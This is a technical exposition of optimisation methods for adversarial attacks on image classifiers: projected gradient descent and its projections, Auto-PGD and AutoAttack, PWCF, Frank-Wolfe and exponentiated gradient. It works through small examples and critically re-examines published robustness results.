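The projection of u is the feasible δ that minimises ‖u − δ‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ limit, both constraints apply to each coordinate separately, so they combine into a single interval:

max(−ε, −xᵢ) ≤ δᵢ ≤ min(ε, 1 − xᵢ)

The nearest point to uᵢ in an interval is uᵢ itself if it lies inside, and otherwise the closer endpoint, so projection clips each uᵢ to its interval. Clipping to the norm limit and then to the box gives the same result as clipping in the opposite order. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) give a proof in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*.

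Under an ℓ2 limit, leave the box aside at first. If u is outside the ball, every δ inside satisfies

‖u − δ‖₂ ≥ ‖u‖₂ − ‖δ‖₂ ≥ ‖u‖₂ − ε

by the triangle inequality. The point εu/‖u‖₂ attains this bound, so the projection rescales u to length ε and keeps its direction.

Adding the box constraint makes the projection harder to compute, because the norm limit links all the coordinates. Clipping after rescaling shortens the perturbation to below the norm limit. If the attack clips first, rescaling shrinks even the coordinates that the box had already cut. Both results are feasible, but in general neither is the nearest feasible point.

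Take the two-feature example again, but let the second feature start at 0.7, so that it can rise by only 0.3. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that flips the answer then has length 0.401. With ε = 0.41, an attack should succeed. A step of length 0.5 from zero gives u = (0.3, 0.4), and the choice of projection decides the outcome:

| Projection | Result | ℓ2 norm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, then clip | (0.246, 0.300) | 0.388 | 0.062 |
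| Clip, then rescale | (0.290, 0.290) | 0.410 | −0.029 |
| Exact | (0.279, 0.300) | 0.410 | −0.038 |

Taking more steps of the same length doesn't make the first method succeed. It settles near (0.255, 0.300), where the margin is still positive. The second method also returns to a positive margin, so the attack has to save the successful point it found earlier. With exact projection, the iterate stays where it is. Shorter steps bring both approximations closer to the exact answer.

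Liang and colleagues found that clipping first usually approximates the projection much better than rescaling first, and they report that the popular AutoAttack package clips first. But the exact projection isn't hard to compute. With a multiplier λ for the norm limit, the problem splits into one small problem per coordinate, with solution uᵢ/(1 + λ), clipped to the box. The attack only has to find the scale 1/(1 + λ) at which the clipped perturbation has length ε. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) gives an algorithm that computes such a scale directly, without a binary search.

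### Why the result lies on the boundary

For a linear model, the lowest loss is always on the boundary of the feasible set, because the attack can lower the loss from any interior point by moving further in the same direction. The same is true of a deep network unless the search reaches an interior point where the gradient is zero.

Sign steps reach the boundary quickly. With a limit of ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, the change to a pixel value goes from zero to the limit in four steps if the gradient for that value keeps the same sign, and clipping then holds it there. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm equals ε as soon as any one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image reaches the limit. With a random start that draws each change uniformly between −ε and ε, the norm already averages 0.9997ε before the first step.

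This does not matter when the question is whether any perturbation within ε fools the model, since a perturbation of norm ε proves that as well as one of norm ε/2. It is misleading when a paper reports the distortion as a result. Chen and colleagues measured a mean distortion for projected gradient descent of 0.277 on MNIST, where the limit was 0.3, and 0.049 on ImageNet, where the limit was 0.05.

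Chen and colleagues attribute the large distortions to the projection. This seems only partly right, because a projection doesn't change interior points. The starting point, step size and stopping rule also matter. In the original two-feature example, sign steps of 0.05 that start from zero and stop at the first success end at (0.3, 0.3), whether the limit is 0.3 or 0.9. Steps of 0.01 end at (0.29, 0.29), close to the minimum of 2/7.

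### Step size, starting points and momentum

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Together these steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, which is enough to reach the boundary of the feasible set from its centre but not to cross the whole set. On CIFAR-10, they used a limit of 8 and steps of 2, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

They tested how much extra steps and extra random starts add on an MNIST model trained against the attack:

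| Steps | Random starts | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Restarts help here even though runs from different starting points end with very similar losses. An image counts as misclassified if any of the 20 runs succeeds, so for a borderline image a slight difference in loss is enough. Twenty starts lower accuracy by 2.8 points but take 20 times the computation, while going from 40 to 100 steps lowers it by 1.4 points and takes 2.5 times the computation. On the CIFAR-10 model, a single sign step reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps to 50.0% and twenty to 45.8%.

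Momentum adds part of the previous movement to the current step, which smooths out a gradient that keeps changing direction. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, it reduced the average number of iterations per successful attack from 6.2 to 4.0 on MNIST and from 8.7 to 5.0 on ImageNet, with almost no change in distortion.

A fixed step size remains a weakness because it doesn't guarantee convergence, even for a convex problem, and a good value for one model can be poor for another. Croce and Hein ran projected gradient descent with momentum for 1,000 iterations on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss generally levelled off after a few iterations. With very small steps this took longer, and the final loss was no better, so running many iterations doesn't by itself make an attack strong.

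### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user chooses only the number of iterations. The method starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the feasible set under ℓ∞, and halves it when progress slows. It therefore explores the feasible set with large steps before refining the best point found so far with smaller ones.

Each iteration first takes an ordinary projected step to a point z. It then combines that step with the previous movement and projects again:

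δₜ₊₁ = P(δₜ + 0.75(z − δₜ) + 0.25(δₜ − δₜ₋₁))

The decision to halve the step size comes at fixed checkpoints. For 100 iterations, these are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the early periods are longer. Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

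In the first period, at least 17 of the 22 steps must improve the loss, or the method halves the step size. After halving, the search returns to the best point so far. Eight halvings would leave a step size of ε/128. Because the checkpoints are fractions of the total number of steps, a longer run explores for longer before it settles. Its loss improves more slowly at first but is better at the end.

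Croce and Hein tested the rule on 43 models with ℓ∞ defences. They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary projected gradient descent, with and without momentum and with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, using the same number of iterations for every attack. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the rescaled margin loss. This is a demanding test, since the best of the six could differ between models. The exceptions were mainly models whose defences hide the gradient, where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best.

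The average gain is smaller than those counts suggest:

| Loss | Best single fixed-step version | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Rescaled margin | 50.47% | 48.53% |

These are average robust accuracies, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The adaptive rule lowered them by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Replacing the cross-entropy with the margin lowered them by more than four points, whichever step rule the attack used. In the worst case, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy left a model's robust accuracy at 89.5%, and nine runs with a targeted version of the rescaled margin brought it to zero. A bad loss can therefore make an evaluation greatly overstate a model's robustness. The adaptive rule is useful mostly because it saves the user from tuning the step size.

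AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD, run on two losses, with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

The same evaluation bears on a conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that no attack using only gradients would do much better than theirs. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model from 47.0% to 44.0%, and that of their MNIST model from 89.6% to 88.5%. On MNIST, nearly all of the improvement came from Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, while Auto-PGD alone left accuracy at 90.6%. The conjecture held up fairly well on these two models, but a model can resist gradient attacks better than other attacks.

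### General constrained solvers

Liang and colleagues criticize projected methods on two grounds. Stopping an attack after a preset number of iterations doesn't show whether it has converged, and projection is practical only for a few norms, mainly ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, because most other distances have no formula for it.

In support of the first criticism, they ran Auto-PGD for 500 iterations on CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 on ImageNet images, and found that it often reached its best loss well after iteration 100, where AutoAttack stops by default. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Auto-PGD fits its schedule to the length of the run. In a run of 500 iterations, it is still taking its longest steps at iteration 100, so reaching the best loss late doesn't show that a run of 100 would have stopped too soon. The broader complaint still holds, since Auto-PGD gives no measure of how close it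 is to a stationary point.

Their alternative, PWCF, uses PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems that can handle functions with corners. At each iteration it builds a quadratic model of the loss and linear models of the constraints, uses them to choose a direction, and searches along that direction for a good step length. It stops when its estimates of stationarity and constraint violation are both below a tolerance, which Liang and colleagues usually set at 0.01. It has to check constraint violation because, unlike a projected method, it can leave the feasible set and may end slightly outside it.

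An image has thousands of box constraints, which slow the solver. PWCF replaces them with a single constraint that the ℓ2 norm of all the violations must be zero. It also caps the loss just past the point where the attack succeeds, because otherwise the solver keeps increasing the loss instead of satisfying the constraints.

With the margin as the loss, the two methods are about equally strong:

| Data and limit | Auto-PGD | PWCF | Both methods, both losses |
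|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 81.06% | 81.02% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 67.71% | 68.20% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 44.06% | 43.52% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 47.54% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

In the last column, an image counts as misclassified if either method succeeds with either the margin or the cross-entropy loss. Liang and colleagues take these results as an argument for using several solvers. But Auto-PGD with both losses gets within 0.4 points of every figure in that column, so most of the benefit comes from the second loss. PWCF can be about ten times slower on these problems, and it barely works with the cross-entropy under ℓ∞, lowering a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 90.8% to 88.7%. Liang and colleagues say they did not design PWCF to beat the best attacks under the usual norms.

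PWCF can also search for the smallest perturbation directly. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, its mean ℓ1 distance was 12.0, compared with 13.9 for Fast Adaptive Boundary. The ℓ2 means were 1.00 and 1.02, respectively, and the ℓ∞ means were equal.

PWCF has a clearer advantage for distances without a usable projection, such as the perceptual distance, which compares two images by the internal activations they produce in a neural network. With this distance and the margin loss, PWCF found a feasible adversarial example for every ImageNet-100 validation image. An earlier attack based on linear approximation and projection succeeded on 38.5% of the images, and a penalty-based one on 97.0%.

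## Frank-Wolfe

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published the Frank-Wolfe method, also called the conditional gradient method, in 1956 for quadratic programming. Chen and colleagues turned it into an attack on image classifiers in 2018. The attack works well, and they reported much smaller perturbations than with projected gradient descent. The lack of a projection has little to do with this difference, although they credited it.

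### One iteration

At the current perturbation δₜ, an iteration has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δₜ.
2. Call the linear minimisation oracle (LMO), the routine that returns the feasible point v with the smallest ⟨g, v⟩.
3. Take the weighted average δₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)δₜ + γv, where the step size γ is between 0 and 1.

In the original two-feature example, under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the oracle always returns (0.3, 0.3), because raising both features as far as possible lowers the margin most. With γ = 0.5, each iteration halves the remaining distance to that corner:

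| Iteration | δ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.150, 0.150) | 0.950 |
| 2 | (0.225, 0.225) | 0.425 |
| 3 | (0.263, 0.263) | 0.163 |
| 4 | (0.281, 0.281) | 0.031 |
| 5 | (0.291, 0.291) | −0.034 |

If the attack stops at its first success, it returns a perturbation of norm 0.291, close to the minimum of 2/7.

The oracle's output also gives the Frank-Wolfe gap, ⟨g, δₜ − v⟩, with almost no extra computation. This is the largest first-order decrease in loss available within the feasible set, and it is zero only at a stationary point. In the example, it is 2.1 at the start and 1.05 after one iteration.

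### The oracle for ℓ∞ and ℓ2

Leave the box aside for now. The oracle has to minimise ⟨g, v⟩ subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε, and Hölder's inequality limits how low it can go:

⟨g, v⟩ ≥ −‖g‖∗‖v‖ ≥ −ε‖g‖∗

Any feasible v that attains −ε‖g‖∗ is therefore a solution.

The steepest-descent directions from projected gradient descent, multiplied by ε, do so. Under an ℓ∞ limit, v = −ε sign(g) gives −ε‖g‖₁, and under an ℓ2 limit, v = −εg/‖g‖₂ gives −ε‖g‖₂. (Under an ℓ1 limit, the oracle changes a single coordinate.)

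Chen and colleagues derive the solution for every ℓp norm with p > 1. Each |vᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1), scaled so that v has norm ε. For p = 3, the two-feature example gives v = ε(0.733, 0.846). Projection onto an ℓ3 ball has no simple formula, so Frank-Wolfe is easier to use here, although few attacks use such norms.

### A sign step and a pull

Substituting the ℓ∞ solution into the weighted average gives

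δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − γε sign(g) − γδₜ

The second term is a sign step of length γε, as in projected gradient descent. The third moves every pixel back towards its original value by a fraction γ of its current change. Chen and colleagues call this term the key advantage of their attack, because it encourages a small distortion. With γ = 1, one iteration from a zero perturbation is the fast gradient sign method.

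However, the pull doesn't make the attack settle at the decision boundary. It grows with the size of the change and exactly cancels the sign step when a pixel has changed by ε. If the gradient keeps the same signs, every pixel approaches this limit and the attack converges to a corner of the feasible set, regardless of where the decision boundary is.

The pull does make a difference when a gradient sign flips. Suppose γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, and the gradient now favours lowering a pixel that the attack has raised by 0.3. The sign step and the pull each lower it by 0.15, so the pixel returns to its original value in one iteration. A pixel already at its original value would move by only 0.15.

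### Keeping the image valid

Chen and colleagues' oracle accounts for the norm constraint but not the valid pixel range, so for images their attack also clips the pixels to that range after each iteration. This clipping is a projection onto a box, so the attack is not strictly projection-free.

This is easy to avoid under ℓ∞. Clipping the oracle's output v, instead of the perturbation, gives the exact solution over the intersection of the ball and the box. The next iterate is then a weighted average of two valid images, so it is also valid.

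Under ℓ2, an attack can fail if its oracle ignores the box. In the version of the two-feature example where the second feature starts at 0.7, that feature can rise by only 0.3. With a limit of 0.41, the oracle returns (0.246, 0.328). Clipping stops the second feature at 0.3, so the attack settles at (0.246, 0.300), where the margin is still 0.062. Projected gradient descent reaches the same point in one step if it rescales before clipping. An exact oracle for the ball and the box would return (0.279, 0.300), and with γ = 0.5 the attack would succeed on its sixth iteration.

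### Step size and momentum

The standard step size, γ = 2/(k + 2) with k counted from zero, needs no tuning. The first step has γ = 1, so it moves all the way to the point the oracle returns and discards the starting point. After K iterations, the perturbation is a weighted average of the K points the oracle has returned, with weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : … : K, so recent gradients count for more than early ones. Chen and colleagues instead kept γ constant in their white-box experiments.

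They also gave the oracle a running average of the gradients instead of the current gradient:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ

The momentum average starts at the first gradient. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.9, so the first gradient still has a weight of 0.9⁴, or about 66%, on the fifth iteration. An attack that ends within five iterations therefore mostly follows the signs of its first gradient, unless later gradients are much larger. Chen and colleagues also prove a convergence rate for the method with momentum.

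### Zig-zagging, away steps and pairwise steps

Under ℓ∞, Frank-Wolfe always moves towards a corner. This is awkward when the best point is on an edge, between two corners. Suppose that the limit is 0.3 and the loss is the squared distance from (0.5, 0), so the best feasible point is (0.3, 0). Suppose also that the attack has reached (0.24, 0), which is a weighted average of three corners:

- (0.3, −0.3) with weight 0.5
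- (0.3, 0.3) with weight 0.4
- (−0.3, 0.3) with weight 0.1

The attack needs to move 0.06 to the right, but the oracle can only return one of the two right-hand corners, and the direction to either goes five times as far up or down as it goes right. Even with the best possible step size, the attack moves to (0.25, 0.05), then to (0.262, −0.034), and continues to zig-zag towards the edge.

The problem is the weight left on (−0.3, 0.3), a corner from earlier in the search. An ordinary step only multiplies that weight by 1 − γ, so it never reaches zero.

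Away-step Frank-Wolfe keeps a list of the corners and their weights. It moves away from the worst corner on the list when this is predicted to reduce the loss more than a standard Frank-Wolfe step. In the example, the away step removes the bad corner and leads to (0.3, −0.033). Pairwise Frank-Wolfe transfers weight from the worst corner to the oracle's new one and leaves the other weights unchanged. Transferring the bad corner's weight of 0.1 to (0.3, 0.3) gives (0.3, 0), the exact solution.

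Both variants must store the corners, each of which is as large as the image under ℓ∞. Their benefit for attacks is doubtful, since an attack often succeeds after a few iterations, before slow convergence near an edge matters. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, found no significant gain from away steps under an ℓ1 limit.

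### The founding experiments

Chen and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. On MNIST, they attacked a six-layer network with 99.3% accuracy, using 1,000 correctly classified images and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. On ImageNet, they attacked Inception V3, which had 78.0% accuracy, using 250 images and a limit of 0.05. They compared Frank-Wolfe with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent, with and without momentum, and tuned the settings by grid search.

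| Attack | MNIST: success | Iterations | Distortion | ImageNet: success | Iterations | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| Projected gradient | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| Projected gradient with momentum | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

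On average, Frank-Wolfe took the fewest iterations and produced the least distortion, and its ImageNet perturbations were less than 40% as large as those of the other iterative attacks.

Most of the saving in iterations comes from momentum. When projected gradient descent also uses momentum, switching to Frank-Wolfe saves only another 0.7 iterations on MNIST and 0.2 on ImageNet. Momentum does not explain the difference in distortion.

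### Where the smaller perturbations came from

A short calculation can test whether the lack of a projection is the reason, as Chen and colleagues argue. If the gradient for a pixel keeps the same sign, each Frank-Wolfe iteration multiplies that pixel's remaining distance to the limit by 1 − γ. After k iterations from zero, its change is

ε(1 − (1 − γ)ᵏ)

The formula bounds the change in every pixel, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest of these changes, so the formula is exact if at least one pixel has a constant sign and enough room in the box. An input to Inception V3 has 268,203 values, so at least one very likely meets these conditions. For sign steps of length η followed by projection, the equivalent formula is min(kη, ε).

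According to the paper's appendix, the step size η for projected gradient descent was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on ImageNet, and the step size γ for Frank-Wolfe was 0.5 on MNIST and 0.1 on ImageNet.

The stopping rule is less explicit. The algorithm as written runs for a set number of iterations, but the paper reports the average number needed "to complete the attack", which implies that each attack stopped at its first success. The distortions support this. Sign steps of 0.1 reach the MNIST limit on the third iteration, so if the attacks had all continued after succeeding, projected gradient descent would almost certainly have had an average distortion of 0.300 instead of 0.277.

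Putting the average numbers of iterations into the two formulas gives:

| Data and method | Length of first step | Predicted distortion | Reported distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, projected gradient | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.277 |
| MNIST, Frank-Wolfe | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.270 | 0.256 |
| ImageNet, projected gradient | 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet, Frank-Wolfe | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

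The predictions are all slightly high, as expected. Both formulas level off as k grows, so attacks that finish early lower the average distortion more than attacks that finish late raise it.

On ImageNet, projected gradient descent took first steps six times as long as Frank-Wolfe's and could reach the limit on its second iteration. The grid search could not have given it steps as short as Frank-Wolfe's, because the smallest step size it tried was 0.01. With sign steps of 0.005, 4.8 iterations would give a distortion of at most 0.024, which would remove at least 0.025 of the 0.030 gap. If those steps succeeded at the same distance as Frank-Wolfe's, nearly the whole gap would disappear. By this estimate, step size explains at least five-sixths of the gap and the pull at most one-sixth.

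Short steps help only because the attack stops when it succeeds. If Frank-Wolfe continued with the same settings, its predicted distortion on ImageNet would be 0.044 after 20 iterations and 0.0497 after 50.

On MNIST, Frank-Wolfe's first step was the longer one, but its later steps shrank to 0.075, 0.0375 and so on. If the gradient's signs stay constant, these are sign steps that halve in length each time. Projected gradient descent with the same schedule would visit the same points, and the projection would never change them. The MNIST gap of 0.021 therefore seems to come from shrinking steps combined with early stopping.

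This calculation can't replace an experiment, and the step size used for projected gradient descent on ImageNet counts against it. Chen and colleagues included 0.01 and 0.02 in their grid, yet chose 0.03. The appendix doesn't give the criterion. If it was the number of iterations, shorter sign steps must have been slower, which is surprising if a perturbation of about 0.02 is usually enough. A run of projected gradient descent with momentum and steps of 0.005 would settle the question, but they don't report one.

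Other results do support the calculation. In the 2020 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, with a distortion limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Frank-Wolfe succeeded on 24.3% of images and projected gradient descent on 24.0%, after averages of 15.8 and 15.6 iterations. Their distortions were almost identical, at 7.48 and 7.49. The formula predicts a similar result for longer attacks, since after 16 iterations it gives 81% of the limit for γ = 0.1 and over 99.9% for γ = 0.5.

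Frank-Wolfe under a fixed limit ε is therefore not a reliable way to find the smallest perturbation. Its result can also depend on ε in a way that fixed sign steps avoid. In the two-feature example with a limit of 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the first iteration goes to (0.45, 0.45) and succeeds, far beyond the minimum of 2/7. Sign steps of 0.05 still stop at (0.3, 0.3).

### What the ℓ2 norm shows about the path

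The ℓ2 norm gives more information about the size of perturbations found under an ℓ∞ limit of ε. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) studies this norm for Frank-Wolfe perturbations. For an input with d values, the norm is at most ε√d, reached only if every value changes by the full ε. The paper divides the norm by this maximum to get a ratio between 0 and 1.

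Their step sizes are c/(c + k) for a constant c, so the first is always 1, and c = 2 gives the standard rule. The perturbation after K iterations is then ε times a weighted average of K sign vectors, with positive weights α₀, α₁, … that sum to 1. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts express the ratio in terms of the angles between these vectors. An equivalent form uses fₗⱼ, the share of values whose gradient sign differs between iterations l and j:

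ratio² = 1 − 4 Σ αₗαⱼfₗⱼ

where the sum covers every pair of iterations once.

With two iterations and the standard step size, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. A value ends at the limit if its gradient keeps its sign, and at a third of the limit if the sign flips. If a quarter of the signs flip, the ratio is about 0.88. A ratio of 1 means that no sign changed, so the iterations after the first did not change the perturbation.

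Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measured the ratio in 20-step attacks, with a limit of 8/255, on CIFAR-10 models of three architectures. The ratio was close to its maximum for models trained to resist attacks and lower for ordinary ones. But the ℓ∞ norm was near the limit for both, which is further evidence that avoiding projection doesn't by itself keep that norm small. Projected gradient descent has no such link between the ratio and the gradients, because a large enough step size pushes nearly every pixel to its limit.

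They also prove that a high ratio keeps the final perturbation close to the earlier ones, so extra iterations achieve little. If the ratio is at least √(1 − η), their bound on the distance between the first and last perturbations, in units of ε√d, is √((K − 1)η). This bound is too small. In the two-step example with a quarter of the signs flipped, η is 0.222 and the bound is 0.47, but the actual distance is 0.67. One step of the proof uses the growing weights in the wrong direction. A correct bound has an extra factor of √(αₖ₋₁/α₀), where αₖ₋₁ is the last weight, so the conclusion still holds in a weaker form.

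### Training against Frank-Wolfe attacks

In adversarial training, each training step first attacks the current batch of images and then trains the model on the perturbed versions. The usual attack is projected gradient descent, and every attack step adds a forward and a backward pass. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts replaced it with Frank-Wolfe. They used ten steps of each method to train ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, then attacked them with projected gradient descent:

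| Training data and limit | Steps in the test attack | Trained with Frank-Wolfe | Trained with projected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 65.62% | 65.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 20 | 47.86% | 47.75% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100 | 47.22% | 47.21% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 20 | 57.36% | 54.46% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100 | 56.42% | 52.88% |

These are robust accuracies, so higher is better. The two methods are practically equal on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary model had an accuracy of 0.01% under the 20-step ℓ∞ attack. Frank-Wolfe leads by about three points on SVHN, but neither method was consistently better across three other architectures on CIFAR-10, and the differences were all within one point. The step-size constant c had little effect, with values from 2 to 6 giving robust accuracies between 47.8% and 48.3%.

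More usefully, Frank-Wolfe attacks can help detect catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the attack used in training but suddenly loses its robustness to longer ones. This can happen when training uses the fast gradient sign method, which saves computation by taking only one step. In a 30-epoch run by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, robustness peaked around epoch 15 and collapsed around epoch 23. The ℓ2 ratio of Frank-Wolfe attacks fell at the same time. It fell even for a two-step attack that fooled the model on only 16% of images, so detection doesn't depend on the attack succeeding.

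They turned this into a training rule. At the start of each epoch, the rule runs two-step Frank-Wolfe attacks on the first few batches and averages their ratios. For the rest of the epoch, it adds two attack steps if the average is below a threshold and halves the number of steps if the average is above it. The best thresholds were about 0.90 for a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 0.88 for 16/255.

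Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report training times similar to those of single-step methods, with better robustness, although the full ten-step approach remains stronger. The gains were smaller on ImageWoof, a set of dog photographs. They also found that a competing signal, the agreement between gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy, may indicate catastrophic overfitting slightly more clearly.

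Frank-Wolfe may suit adversarial training because training attacks have few steps. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues tested Frank-Wolfe and projected gradient descent in the same attack, with the same loss and the same kind of random start. The loss combines the margin, measured in probabilities, with a temporary reward for moving the model's output away from its original value. Frank-Wolfe was stronger with 10 steps, and projected gradient descent was stronger with 100. They therefore recommend Frank-Wolfe for training and projected gradient descent for evaluating defences.

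The random start may help explain the difference. The attack begins at a random corner of the ℓ∞ ball, so about half the pixels start at the wrong end of their allowed range. Frank-Wolfe moves each of these by 2γε in its first iteration and leaves the others unchanged, so it corrects a bad start quickly. This speed matters less when many steps are available.

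## Exponentiated gradient

Projected gradient descent and Frank-Wolfe build up a perturbation by addition. Exponentiated gradient works by multiplication, so an entry that is already large changes faster than a small one. Kivinen and Warmuth designed it for a predictor that takes a weighted average of its inputs and learns the weights from a stream of examples. The weights form a probability vector, which means that none is negative and they sum to 1. For a loss with gradient g, one step is

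wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(−ηgᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−ηgⱼ)

The exponential raises the weights whose gradient entries are lowest relative to the others, and dividing by Z brings the total back to 1. Adding the same number to every gradient entry doesn't change the new weights, because it cancels in the division.

In the two-feature example, let w describe how to divide a fixed total change between the two features. The gradient of the margin is proportional to (−3, −4), and we can choose η so that the exponents are 3 and 4. Each step then multiplies the ratio of the second weight to the first by e (about 2.72). The weights start at (0.5, 0.5) and go to (0.269, 0.731), then (0.119, 0.881), then (0.047, 0.953). They approach (0, 1), the best division under an ℓ1 limit, but never reach it.

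### Deriving the update from entropy

The update is the exact solution of the small optimisation problem introduced earlier. With v for the current weights, the problem is:

minimise η⟨g, w⟩ + Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ) subject to Σ wᵢ = 1

With a multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives

ηgᵢ + ln(wᵢ/vᵢ) + 1 + λ = 0

and therefore wᵢ = vᵢ exp(−ηgᵢ) exp(−1 − λ). The last factor is the same for every weight. Since the weights must sum to 1, it has to be 1/Z. The problem needs no separate constraint to keep the weights positive, because an exponential is always positive.

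Mirror descent builds its distances from a convex function R. The distance from v to w is the Bregman divergence,

R(w) − R(v) − ⟨∇R(v), w − v⟩

which is the gap between R at w and the tangent to R at v. If R is half the squared Euclidean length, the divergence is half the squared distance and the method is ordinary gradient descent. If R is the negative entropy, Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, the divergence between two probability vectors is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A common starting point is the uniform vector, with every weight equal to 1/d, because it minimises the negative entropy, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes.

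One can also split the update into a step and a projection, as in projected gradient descent. The gradient of the negative entropy has entries 1 + ln wᵢ, so the step takes the logarithm of each weight, subtracts ηgᵢ and exponentiates. This gives yᵢ = wᵢ exp(−ηgᵢ). These entries generally don't sum to 1, so the method then finds the probability vector nearest to y in this divergence. According to the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), this projection amounts to dividing y by the sum of its entries.

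The proof takes one line. Let Y be the sum of the entries of y. For any probability vector w,

Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/yᵢ) = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/(yᵢ/Y)) − ln Y

The first term on the right is the divergence between two probability vectors, w and y/Y. It is never negative and is zero only when w = y/Y. The second term doesn't depend on w, so y/Y is the nearest point. Exponentiated gradient therefore projects y by dividing it by Y.

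Euclidean projection onto the same set subtracts an equal amount from every entry and sets any negative results to zero. It maps (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3, 0), whereas dividing by the sum gives (0.6, 0.333, 0.067) and keeps the smallest entry positive.

### Why a zero stays at zero

If a weight is exactly zero, a multiplicative update leaves it at zero, however large the gradient. The divergence for a move from zero to any positive value is infinite.

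With exact arithmetic and a positive start, the weights never reach zero. But Kivinen and Warmuth also proposed a cheaper version that replaces the exponentials with a linear approximation:

wᵢ ← wᵢ(1 − η(gᵢ − ḡ)), where ḡ = Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ

This keeps the sum at 1 without a division. From (0.5, 0.5) with gradient (−3, −4) and η = 0.5, it gives (0.375, 0.625), close to the exact (0.378, 0.622). With η = 2, it gives (0, 1), and the first feature's weight stays at 0 in every later step. Kivinen and Warmuth warned of this problem, although they had no trouble with it in some very preliminary experiments.

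The natural starting point for finding an adversarial perturbation δ is the original image, where every entry of δ is zero, so a purely multiplicative search would never leave it. The entries of δ are also negative wherever the attack darkens a pixel, and they need not sum to 1.

### Doubling the coordinates

Kivinen and Warmuth's signed variant, EG±, solves these problems by writing the perturbation as a difference, δ = u⁺ − u⁻. Both parts have only positive entries, and their 2d entries together sum to a fixed total U. One step is

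uᵢ⁺ ← U uᵢ⁺ exp(−ηUgᵢ) / Z

uᵢ⁻ ← U uᵢ⁻ exp(ηUgᵢ) / Z

where Z is the sum of all 2d products of an old entry and its exponential. If the two parts start out equal, δ starts at zero although none of the entries is zero. The ℓ1 norm of δ is at most U, because |uᵢ⁺ − uᵢ⁻| can't exceed uᵢ⁺ + uᵢ⁻. An attack with an ℓ1 limit can therefore set U = ε.

Here are four steps on the two-feature example with U = 0.52 and ηU = 0.5, starting with all four entries at 0.13:

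| Step | δ | ℓ1 norm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.181, 0.308) | 0.490 | 0.223 |
| 2 | (0.139, 0.380) | 0.519 | 0.063 |
| 3 | (0.095, 0.425) | 0.520 | 0.015 |
| 4 | (0.062, 0.458) | 0.520 | −0.018 |

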